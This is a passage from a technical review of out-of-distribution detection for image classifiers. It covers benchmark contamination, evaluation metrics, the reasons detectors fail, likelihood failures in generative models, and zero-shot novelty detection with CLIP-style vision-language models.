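Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other pictures happened to contain a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

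These errors lower the scores of good detectors. In a photograph of a flying fox, one strong network confidently recognised oranges, a known class, in the background, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A weaker network labelled the photograph "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was scored as detecting novelty. If the pictures of known objects in Species score like other known pictures, even a perfect detector would have an FPR@95 of about 54%. On SSB-hard, its AUROC would be only about 0.79, which would limit its average on OpenOOD's two near sets to about 0.90.

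Removing the contaminated pictures from Species cut one network's FPR@95 by about 26 points with softmax and 33 points with the Mahalanobis distance. The contamination had made both detectors look worse than they were and understated the newer Mahalanobis detector's advantage.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and checked every picture themselves. The table shows the FPR@95 for some of the networks they tested, averaged over the 64 classes. The best of up to eleven detectors was chosen after the results were known, so its score looks slightly better than it should.

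| Network | Pre-trained on a larger collection? | Accuracy | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Yes | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 27.5% (Mahalanobis) |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 86.3% | 47.2% | 49.6% | 40.5% (ReAct) |
| BiT | Yes | 82.3% | 67.8% | 50.0% | 40.7% (ViM) |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Yes | 86.8% | 63.2% | 87.4% | 55.7% (maximum logit) |
| ViT-B | No | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% (relative Mahalanobis) |
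| ResNet-50 | No | 80.4% | 72.4% | 85.9% | 62.1% (similarity to class averages) |

Newer detectors can clearly beat softmax on this clean test, but which ones do depends on the network. Compared with softmax, the Mahalanobis distance nearly halves the miss rate of the pre-trained ViT-B but raises the EfficientNet's by 24 points. A network's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well its best detector performs. With their best detectors, BiT misses far fewer novel pictures than the EfficientNet despite being less accurate, probably because its pre-training produced more useful features.

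One concern with pre-training is that its data may include the "unknown" classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared NINCO classes that appear in the larger pre-training collection with those that do not, and found no substantial difference in how much pre-training helped.

Averages also hide large failures. The best combination, ViT-B with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted as known 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the known class "sea lion", and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Some detectors failed on inputs that should be easy to reject. With a ConvNeXt, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white or grey image, whereas softmax rejected them all. A broken or covered camera could produce such images.

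### New classes without a new source

Even with clean labels, novel pictures from a different source can introduce covariate shift. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) therefore took 31,807 pictures in 637 unknown classes from the larger database that contains ImageNet-1K. Covariate shift is small because the whole database was collected by the same procedure. They averaged each detector's AUROC over 13 convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNets.

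| Novelty score | OpenImage-O (different source) | ImageNet-OOD (same source) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Maximum cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 |

ASH's lead of 0.055 over softmax disappears, and the best detector leads by only 0.009. When the known classes were shown as drawings and other artistic versions, every detector's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, so a drawing of a known object usually scored as more novel than an ordinary photograph of an unknown one. Softmax scored highest, at 0.480, while ViM scored 0.359.

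Differences between the two tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with the large gains on NINCO. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used networks that had not been pre-trained on a larger collection, while the largest gains on NINCO came from networks that had. They also excluded all living things because the database's categories for organisms overlap confusingly, whereas more than half of NINCO's classes are species. Their result is strong evidence that several popular detectors respond to changes of source, but it doesn't rule out that better features could improve detection.

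Another test measured how well each score catches any input that the classifier gets wrong, including misclassified pictures of known classes. On this test, softmax beat every newer detector, with an AUROC of 0.869 against 0.841 for the maximum logit. The two scores rank pictures of unknown classes almost identically. The maximum logit looks better at finding new classes only because it rates misclassified pictures of known classes as more familiar than softmax does, which makes those errors harder to catch.

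### The dispute over AUROC

AUROC does not measure whether the classifier labels known inputs correctly. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, reject it as a measure of open-set recognition for this reason. They prefer the OSCR curve. For each threshold, it shows the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly, and the share of unknown inputs that it wrongly accepts.

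Bisgin and colleagues compared 15 combinations of training and scoring methods on three tests built from ImageNet. In the easiest test, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown ones include vehicles and food. In the hardest, the known and unknown classes are close relatives. Some of the training methods also used outliers, which the researchers call "negative" examples.

On the easiest test, with a network trained on negative examples, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.979 and OpenMax had 0.954. But when thresholds were set to accept 1% of unknown inputs, the system correctly labelled 50% of known inputs with the maximum logit and 59% with OpenMax. At 0.1%, the figures were 21% and 36%. OpenMax is therefore the better choice for an operator who can tolerate few false acceptances, despite its lower AUROC.

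Bisgin and colleagues conclude that Vaze and colleagues' argument for the maximum logit depends partly on which performance measure is used. On the hardest test, with ordinary training, the maximum logit again had a higher AUROC than softmax, 0.836 versus 0.801. But at a threshold that accepted 10% of unknown inputs as known, the maximum logit labelled 52% of known inputs correctly, compared with 54% for softmax. No method offered a reasonable improvement over softmax on that test.

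AUROC is useful because it isolates the detector's task and requires no threshold. Zhang and colleagues treat recognising unknown inputs and classifying known ones as separate goals, and report accuracy alongside AUROC. That is reasonable for comparing detectors on the same classifier, but it cannot replace a test at the threshold an operator intends to use.

### Controlled tuning and the newest tests

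When developers tune a detector on novel pictures, the usual safeguard is to tune on one half of a novel dataset and test on the other. Lee and Kang (2026) show in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that this isn't enough, because a detector can learn to recognise that particular dataset. They compared this safeguard with a stricter check, in which they tuned the detector on the other novel datasets and tested it on one it had never seen.

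| Detector | ImageNet-1K, usual check | ImageNet-1K, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based score with nothing to tune | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear detector fitted to all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet-1K, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappears. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the fitted detector does worse than the one with nothing to tune. Training on negative examples has a similar weakness. On Bisgin and colleagues' hardest test, it raised softmax's AUROC from 0.736 to 0.912 for the negative classes, but only from 0.801 to 0.834 for classes absent from training.

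Developers of new methods can reasonably reply that Zhang and colleagues, who include developers of ViM and the nearest-neighbour score, already keep separate novel pictures for tuning. Lee and Kang found that using such a set to choose a single constant does not inflate results. Their own score, which needs no tuning, beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks. Zhang and colleagues also observe that near and far scores tend to rise together, and that detection of near novelty may have improved more slowly because developers designed their methods around far tests. Some developers now use the cleaned sets, as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does with NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

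*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., September 2026) introduced a harder test, using novel pictures found in ImageNet-1K's validation set. Earlier annotators could not assign 2,597 of the set's 50,000 pictures to any known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues identified 655 of these as members of other classes, including a picture of a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels "electric ray". These pictures come from the same source as the known ones, so a detector cannot rely on a difference in source to spot them.

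Twenty-one detectors were tested on each of eight classifiers. The best combination accepted 64.4% of the novel pictures, and the best detector for a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. No system tested, including models that use text, accepted fewer than 51% of them. For the strongest classifier, the best detector was only 2.8 percentage points ahead of the runner-up.

Progress on NINCO has been better. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that one recent network, EVA02-L, has an FPR@95 3.8 times as high on the new test as on NINCO. Its FPR@95 on NINCO is therefore roughly 17% to 21%, compared with 27.5% for the best combination in 2023. The new test's pictures are also an extreme selection, since each had passed ImageNet's human checks under a wrong label and more than half show close relatives of the class named by that label. A detector would probably miss a smaller share of more ordinary novelties.

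## Experiments on why detectors fail

Li and colleagues argued at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong quantity. Such a detector measures how unusual an input's features are, or how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither is the probability that the input comes from outside the known classes, and their experiments look for cases where these measures are a poor guide to it. They therefore think that when a detector accepts most of the novel pictures in a hard test, the problem is more basic than imprecision, which a better formula or a larger network could reduce.

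### Differences that the features miss

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' when plotted along the two main directions of variation. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, since fur alone would distinguish a cat from a truck.

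A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other directions, so for larger networks the researchers measured how much information the features contain about whether a picture is novel. They fitted a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to features from four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, using pictures labelled as known or novel. Even with these labels, which no real detector has, the oracle could not cleanly separate held-out known and novel pictures on difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD.

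They also tested how well the Mahalanobis distance uses the information in the features. They found the directions in which known and novel features together vary most, and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. For example, if the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 0.78, the distance with selected directions 0.90 and the oracle 0.93, the ordinary distance falls 0.22 short of a perfect score. Of that, 0.07 is due to information missing from the features, 0.12 to irrelevant directions and 0.03 to other causes.

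A designer with only known data cannot make this selection, because the useful directions depend on the kind of novel input. For the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that worked best against ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. ViM and a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance try to discount irrelevant directions using known data alone, but they helped the transformers little or not at all.

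The oracle's estimate of what the features contain can be too low or too high. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, while an oracle fitted to one novel dataset may learn to recognise that dataset rather than novelty in general, as Lee and Kang's fitted detector did. This is less of a concern with ImageNet-OOD, because its known and novel pictures share a source.

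Later work found a similar gap outside photographs. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on a classifier of scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of the network in 25 patterns and records the effects as 77 numbers. At first its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the supposedly novel class, memos, had mistakenly been included in both the network's training data and the detector's reference data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

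The table shows the corrected results for four classes, each withheld in turn. The last column gives the results of a linear classifier fitted to the same 77 numbers with the novel examples labelled.

| Withheld class | Detector using the 77 numbers | Mahalanobis distance on ordinary features | Classifier given novel labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| Résumé | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.992 |
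| Form | 0.891 | 0.914 | 0.967 |
| Scientific | 0.818 | 0.862 | 0.959 |

Balachandran regards this gap as an instance of the one Li and colleagues found. The gap is moderate here, and detectors that never saw a novel document still did fairly well. In a collection of newsgroup posts, a withheld group about Macintosh hardware was harder to detect. Every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on it, while the classifier with labels reached 0.882.

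In materials science, detectors seem to fail because the information they need is missing. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector without access to novel examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score for random guessing. Even linear classifiers trained with novel examples averaged only 0.543, so a better distance formula would have had little information to use.

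### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on logits can also fail because a classifier may have low confidence on a known input for good reasons. Many ImageNet pictures contain several known objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these pictures and compared them with the novel pictures in ImageNet-OOD. The networks had much lower confidence on pictures with several valid labels than on other known pictures, and the AUROC for separating these multi-label pictures from novel ones was only about 0.6.

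Whether this matters depends on what the flag is for. Someone who only wants to avoid wrong labels may be happy to send both ambiguous and novel pictures to a human, but someone looking for new classes would waste much of their time on pictures of crowded desks.

Novel inputs can also produce confident answers. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet-1K were about as confident on the "striped" pictures in Textures as on known pictures, so logit-based scores did little better than guessing. Some of that confidence may have been justified, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found an object from a known class in about a quarter of all Textures pictures.

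A broader test covered 14 networks and three novel datasets. The maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy also averaged more than 60%. Contamination by known objects cannot explain most of these errors, because ImageNet-OOD and iNaturalist contain few such objects and had higher error rates than Textures.

A test on language is less persuasive. The classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI has the same task and three labels, so this is covariate shift, and a good classifier should arguably accept such inputs. The classifier accepted 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

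### What outlier training costs

A classifier can be given an extra "other" class, trained on examples from outside its known classes. In their experiment with keyboards and porcupines, Li and colleagues found that this helps only with novelties that resemble those examples.

Outlier exposure has a different drawback. It can make a model uncertain about unusual pictures of known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers. The outliers improved detection for most sets of new classes, though not for handwritten digits. But accuracy on known classes fell by over 10 points under covariate shift, when the pictures came from other collections or had distortions such as blur and fog. Accuracy also fell on ordinary pictures of known classes.

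This trade-off might be acceptable for a medical system that refers every unusual scan to a doctor, but it is a poor one for a car that must recognise pedestrians in fog. The experiment used one network design and one collection of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ in other systems.

### Why model uncertainty can vanish

Plausible models disagree less as known data accumulate, because their disagreement reflects doubt about which model fits those data. Li and colleagues argue that if disagreement were the right measure of novelty, there would be no novel inputs once data were unlimited, because the disagreement would disappear.

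A model with a single weight shows the effect. Before training, the weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Every known example has a feature value of 1, and its label provides a measurement of the weight with a noise variance of 1. After *n* examples, the variance of the weight is

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

For a novel input with a feature value of 10, the model's output is 10 times as uncertain as the weight. The output's standard deviation is 3.0 after ten examples and 0.1 after 10,000, although the input is just as far from the known data.

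To test this on images, Li and colleagues put a Bayesian layer on top of a trained ResNet-18 and taught it to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the range of plausible settings narrowed and novelty detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single fixed model.

The results in Raina and Schmah's *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) fit this argument. With 5,000 training examples or fewer, Bayesian scores beat the corresponding ordinary scores on handwritten digits and small photographs. Disagreement between models can also collapse when the models get larger, without any new data. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), random forests disagreed less as each forest gained trees, because the average of a large forest hardly depends on which trees it contains.

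However, the collapse requires that known data determine every weight. If the example had a second feature that was zero for all known inputs, no amount of known data would constrain that feature's weight, and the weight's variance would stay at 1. A novel input with a value of 10 on this feature would then always produce an output with a standard deviation of at least 10.

The weights of a large network can change in many ways without affecting its predictions on the training data. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, uses this fact in a Bayesian method. It varies the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the training predictions unchanged, and checks whether the prediction for a new input changes. Miani reports state-of-the-art detection for large models. The method is a good answer to the claim that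 model uncertainty must vanish, but it cannot help with a dog whose features match a cat's, because any change that preserves the prediction for the cat also preserves it for the dog.

### When novel images look more likely

A generative model seems better suited to the task, since it learns the distribution of known inputs instead of the boundaries between classes. The results in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) were therefore surprising. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a model that can calculate the exact density of any image, and reported the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

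| Training images | Known test images | Novel images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. This means the model typically gives a house number a density about $10^{994}$ times as high as that of a picture like those it trained on. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers.

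Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to how much the pixels vary. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but less variation, so they "sit inside" the known data. Suppose each known input is 1,000 independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and novel inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9. A perfect model of the known data would give a typical novel input a density about $10^{41}$ times as high as a typical known one. Their formal analysis is an approximation for a restricted kind of Glow, but it correctly predicted that making pictures greyer would raise their likelihood, and plain, uniform images had the highest likelihood. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports that the effect is strongest when the known images are more complex than the novel ones.

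This suggests flagging inputs whose density is either too high or too low. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). The test checks whether an input belongs to the typical set, the region where nearly all samples from the model fall. It succeeded in many cases where density had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models.

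Typicality also depends on what one measures. The centre of the earlier 1,000-dimensional bell-shaped distribution is highly atypical when measured by distance, but Li and colleagues point out that the average of its values is 0, which is typical. An input with every value at 1 has a typical distance but a very unusual average. A designer who doesn't know what novelties to expect has no obvious reason to prefer either measure.

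Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the models instead. They argue that the true density of a house-number image under the CIFAR-10 distribution should be zero, because nobody would expect to draw one from it, even with unlimited samples. They also show that a model can generate good images and fit held-out known data well but still fail to detect novelty.

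Experiments with newer models suggest one source of such errors. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet-1K. It did reasonably well at detecting pictures from the iNaturalist dataset as novel but failed badly on the Textures dataset. It could often reconstruct the Textures pictures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them. The model's ability to reproduce local patterns evidently extends to images that contain those patterns but no known object.

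The problem remains open despite a series of proposed corrections, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes it as a limit on the reliability of likelihood scores. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected order of likelihood scores by disturbing an input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of known examples. The correction works even when the model receives meaningless noise in place of the original picture, so in that case the information about novelty must come from the comparison with the stored examples.

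### Density and the probability of novelty

Even a perfect density model may not give the quantity a detector needs. Let *p(x)* be the density of an input among known inputs, *q(x)* its density among novel ones, and α the share of all inputs that are novel. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,q(x)}{\alpha\,q(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x)}$$

Suppose α is 10% and the known density *p(x)* is fixed at 0.01. The input then has a 0.1% chance of being novel if *q(x)* is 0.0001, a 10% chance if *q(x)* is 0.01, and a 92% chance if *q(x)* is 1.

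Density also depends on how the inputs are recorded. If known values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is the same at 0.1 and 0.9. If a designer records the squares of these values instead, the density at 0.81 is a ninth of the density at 0.01, although the inputs are the same. The ratio *q(x)*/*p(x)* doesn't change, because squaring multiplies both densities at each point by the same factor.

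Fine detail can mislead a density score in a similar way. Li and colleagues imagine known data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that tracks breeds will give each dog breed one hundredth the probability it gives each cat breed. Every dog will then look more novel than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other species.

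A better model of known data can therefore be a worse detector. In the earlier generative-model example, where known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, the exact density of the known inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far below zero gives 0.921, the best possible, because it scores larger values as more novel. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real images when they modelled the features of a ResNet-50 and made the model cruder in steps. At each step, the model fitted the known data less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

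Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a perfect density model would be a perfect detector if known and novel inputs never overlapped. In that case, *p(x)* is zero for every novel input, so the formula gives a probability of 1 that the input is novel, whatever *q(x)* is. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' objection, since the bell curves overlap. In practice, though, a model has to assign some density to inputs it has never seen, and the house-number results show how wrong that density can be.

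*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik) argues that a ratio of densities is the principled method for detection, and more than a patch for density scores. The detector is then limited by how well the designer's stand-in for the novel inputs matches the real ones.

### Broader training and narrower targets

Detectors have accepted fewer novel images as known when the network was trained on far more than the known classes, which is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading. In Li and colleagues' tests, the maximum logit accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD pictures with a ResNet-50 and 45% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large network pre-trained on 142 million images. More recently, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best detector for EVA02-L accepted 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, 5.8% of OpenImage-O and 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants.

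The first of these figures is hard to interpret because EVA02-L was trained on the larger database from which ImageNet-OOD takes its "unknown" classes. In a survey of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for networks pre-trained on that database, though their accuracy on known classes barely changed. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pre-training helped about as much with NINCO classes missing from the pre-training data, so the benefit of broad training probably doesn't come only from having seen the "unknown" classes before.

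Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training helps, but stress its limits. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but that holds only for a fixed set of features, since another network may learn better ones. An AUROC near 0.95 would still be a large improvement on most current detectors. The larger loss comes from not knowing which features matter, and the best of six standard scores stayed well below the oracle as networks grew.

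Another reply is that a detector doesn't need to catch every possible novelty. A few months before the ICML paper, Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection can succeed when a gap separates known from novel inputs. They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks often have favourable properties like this one. The results for plants and scanned documents are consistent with this. An engineer who can specify the likely novelties can check for the gap, or collect examples of those novelties and train the detector on them.

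However, the gap has to exist in the features that the detector uses. People can easily tell a dog from a cat, but the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs and cats together. Its designer could have discovered this problem before putting the system into use by testing it on a few pictures of dogs, but designers of self-driving cars don't have pictures of the unexpected things their cars will encounter.

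## Tests of models with open vocabularies

A designer who has no pictures of an unexpected object may still be able to name it, and vision-language models can use that name for detection because they learn from images paired with text instead of from a fixed list of classes. One of the best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such broad training eliminates unknown classes and concluded that it does not, because anyone who uses the model as a classifier still has to give it a finite list of labels.

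### Matching images to labels

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training moves each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions. To classify a picture, the user writes a short text for each label, such as "this is a photo of a cat", and CLIP returns the label whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The user can change the labels without retraining CLIP.

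Like an ordinary classifier, CLIP gives every picture one of the listed labels. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a test called maximum concept matching. It applies softmax to the similarities $s_i$ and flags the picture if the highest result is too low:

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

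The temperature τ sets how much small differences count, and Ming and colleagues set it to 1. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) calls a method "zero-shot" if it uses no pictures of the known classes, although setting a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures still requires some. With a single CLIP model, the test accepted 0.08% of novel pictures when the known classes were types of car, but 33% when they were 100 varied ImageNet classes.

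### Negative labels

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of labels that describe none of the known classes. Their score is the known labels' share of the total:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{\text{negative}} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here τ is 0.01, and a low score means novelty. The similarities in the table are invented but typical of CLIP, which usually gives about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatch.

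| Label | Photograph of a cat | Photograph of an aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| cat (known) | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| dog (known) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| aeroplane (negative) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| helicopter (negative) | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| teapot (negative) | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Maximum concept matching gives both photographs 0.52, because "cat" leads "dog" by 0.08 in each. With the negative labels, the cat scores almost exactly 1 and the aeroplane about 0.00002. The list doesn't need the exact name, because without "aeroplane" the match with "helicopter" still lowers the score to 0.018. But if "teapot" is the only negative label, the aeroplane scores 0.998 and will probably pass as a cat.

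Jiang and colleagues take their negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words, keeping the 10,000 nouns and adjectives least similar to the known labels. Using many labels helps because chance matches average out. Suppose a known picture matches 1% of the negative labels and a novel one matches 2%. With 100 labels, the expected counts are 1 and 2, which are easy to confuse. With 10,000, they are 100 and 200, and chance typically shifts them by only 10 to 14. But each additional label is more similar to the known labels, and so less useful. The share of novel pictures accepted fell from 36% with 1,000 labels to 25% with 10,000, then rose to 32% with 50,000.

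The table shows the FPR@95 of three methods with ImageNet-1K as the known data. CLIPN, from *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023), trains a second text encoder on "no" prompts, so that a picture can match either "cat" or "no cat".

| Method | iNaturalist plants | SUN (scenes) | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
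| CLIPN | 23.9% | 26.2% | 33.5% | 40.8% | 31.1% |
| Negative labels | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |

The figures for Places are hard to interpret because Bitterwolf and colleagues found a known object in 59.5% of its pictures. If that share holds here, the negative-label method flagged at least 24% of the Places pictures even though they showed a known object.

Choosing labels far from the known classes also excludes words such as "wolf" that would help a dog classifier detect novel animals similar to dogs. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and ten others as the novel data, the method accepted 40% of novel pictures as known, compared with 60% for maximum concept matching.

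Newer methods use a language model to propose the labels. *NegAS* (2026) does this for object detection and keeps the proposals least similar to the known labels. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that also accepts images. For near novelty, it gives the model a typical picture of each known class. These pictures kept the proposals too close to the known classes for far novelty, so it uses artificial pictures of outliers there instead. On far tests with birds, cars, food and pets as known classes, the method accepted 1.4% of novel pictures on average, only slightly fewer than the 1.6% accepted by thresholding the highest similarity.

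### When the right label is missing

Miller and colleagues used a harder test, in which they showed six models the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the correct label removed. In the second round, every available label is wrong, so the model should reject the picture. Many of the remaining 999 labels are closely related to the missing one, such as other breeds of dog.

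With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round, the best model still accepted about 53% of the pictures whose label was missing, and CLIP with its softmax score accepted about 69%. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct discarded at least 88% of the correct ones. Raw similarity did worse than softmax here, although it did better in Xu and colleagues' far tests. This is probably because an aeroplane has a low similarity to every bird name, whereas a dog of an unlisted breed closely matches the names of other breeds.

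Both accuracy and detection got worse when Miller and colleagues added WordNet nouns related to the ImageNet classes, even though listing every possible label would avoid the problem in theory. Jiang and colleagues' extra labels helped because they were far from the known classes and were used only to detect novelty.

Even meaningless labels can reduce errors. When Miller and colleagues added 2,500 random strings such as "braxl" to the labels of the model ImageBind, the number of wrong answers in the second round fell from 50,000 to about 22,900. But the model also assigned some pictures of known classes to the strings, which cut accuracy from 76.8% to 68.4%. In some other models, the strings mostly caught errors that already had low confidence.

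The performance of zero-shot detectors also depends on how familiar the whole subject is. *COOkeD* (2025) reports that CLIP is very poor at detecting near novelty in pictures of textures, and that a small ResNet-18 trained on such pictures clearly beats it.

### Pretraining exposure

The models in Miller and colleagues' test had usually learned the missing concept. When the correct label was on the list, they named between 62% and 79% of the pictures correctly, and removing the label did not change the model. Ming and colleagues likewise define novelty relative to the user's classes, regardless of what was in the model's pretraining data. These tests therefore measure whether a system detects that something is missing from a list, which is the narrowest of the three limits in the first section. The label "aeroplane" identifies the aeroplane in the example because CLIP has learned what aeroplanes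 look like.

*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this problem "OOD information leakage" and recommends tests on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) offers a partial defence, noting that average performance barely fell when CLIP's developers left out the test pictures that also appeared in the pretraining data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) disputes that analysis. Using a small subset of the pretraining data, it links overlap to better results on tests of covariate shift.

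Neither finding is conclusive for new classes, because a test picture with no copy in the pretraining data may still show a kind of object that appears in many other pictures there. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that the source of the pretraining data affected novelty detection more than the amount did. That would make sense if exposure to particular concepts matters, but data sources also differ in other ways.

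Pretraining exposure helps a shop that wants to sort listed products and reject everything else. It is a problem only if someone takes a good score as evidence that the model would detect kinds of objects that were absent from its pretraining data.

### Concepts that models match poorly

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the limits of the models' own concepts. Its benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 560 concept phrases in seven categories: things that change with time, fictional things, culturally specific things, fine detail and texture, altered environments, unusual viewpoints, and pictures containing misleading text. Luo and colleagues gathered pictures from web searches and image generators and removed those that resembled common or rarer reference categories, which left 30,752. From these they formed a hard subset of 14,285 pictures that one CLIP model scored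 as having low similarity to their assigned concept.

A model "recognises" a concept if the similarity between the picture and "a photo of" that concept exceeds a threshold. Because models differ in their usual similarities, each gets its own threshold, which Luo and colleagues set in three steps:

1. Take 2,000 ordinary pictures, 500 each from collections of handwritten digits, pets and two sets of common objects.
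2. For each picture, find its highest similarity to any of the 553 concept phrases that remain in the full set.
3. Sort these 2,000 values and use the 1,901st smallest as the threshold.

As in the conformal tests, at most 5% of new pictures from the same ordinary sources should then exceed the threshold for even one phrase.

Luo and colleagues tested 37 models and variants. The table gives the average share of pictures recognised.

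| Release year | Models | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
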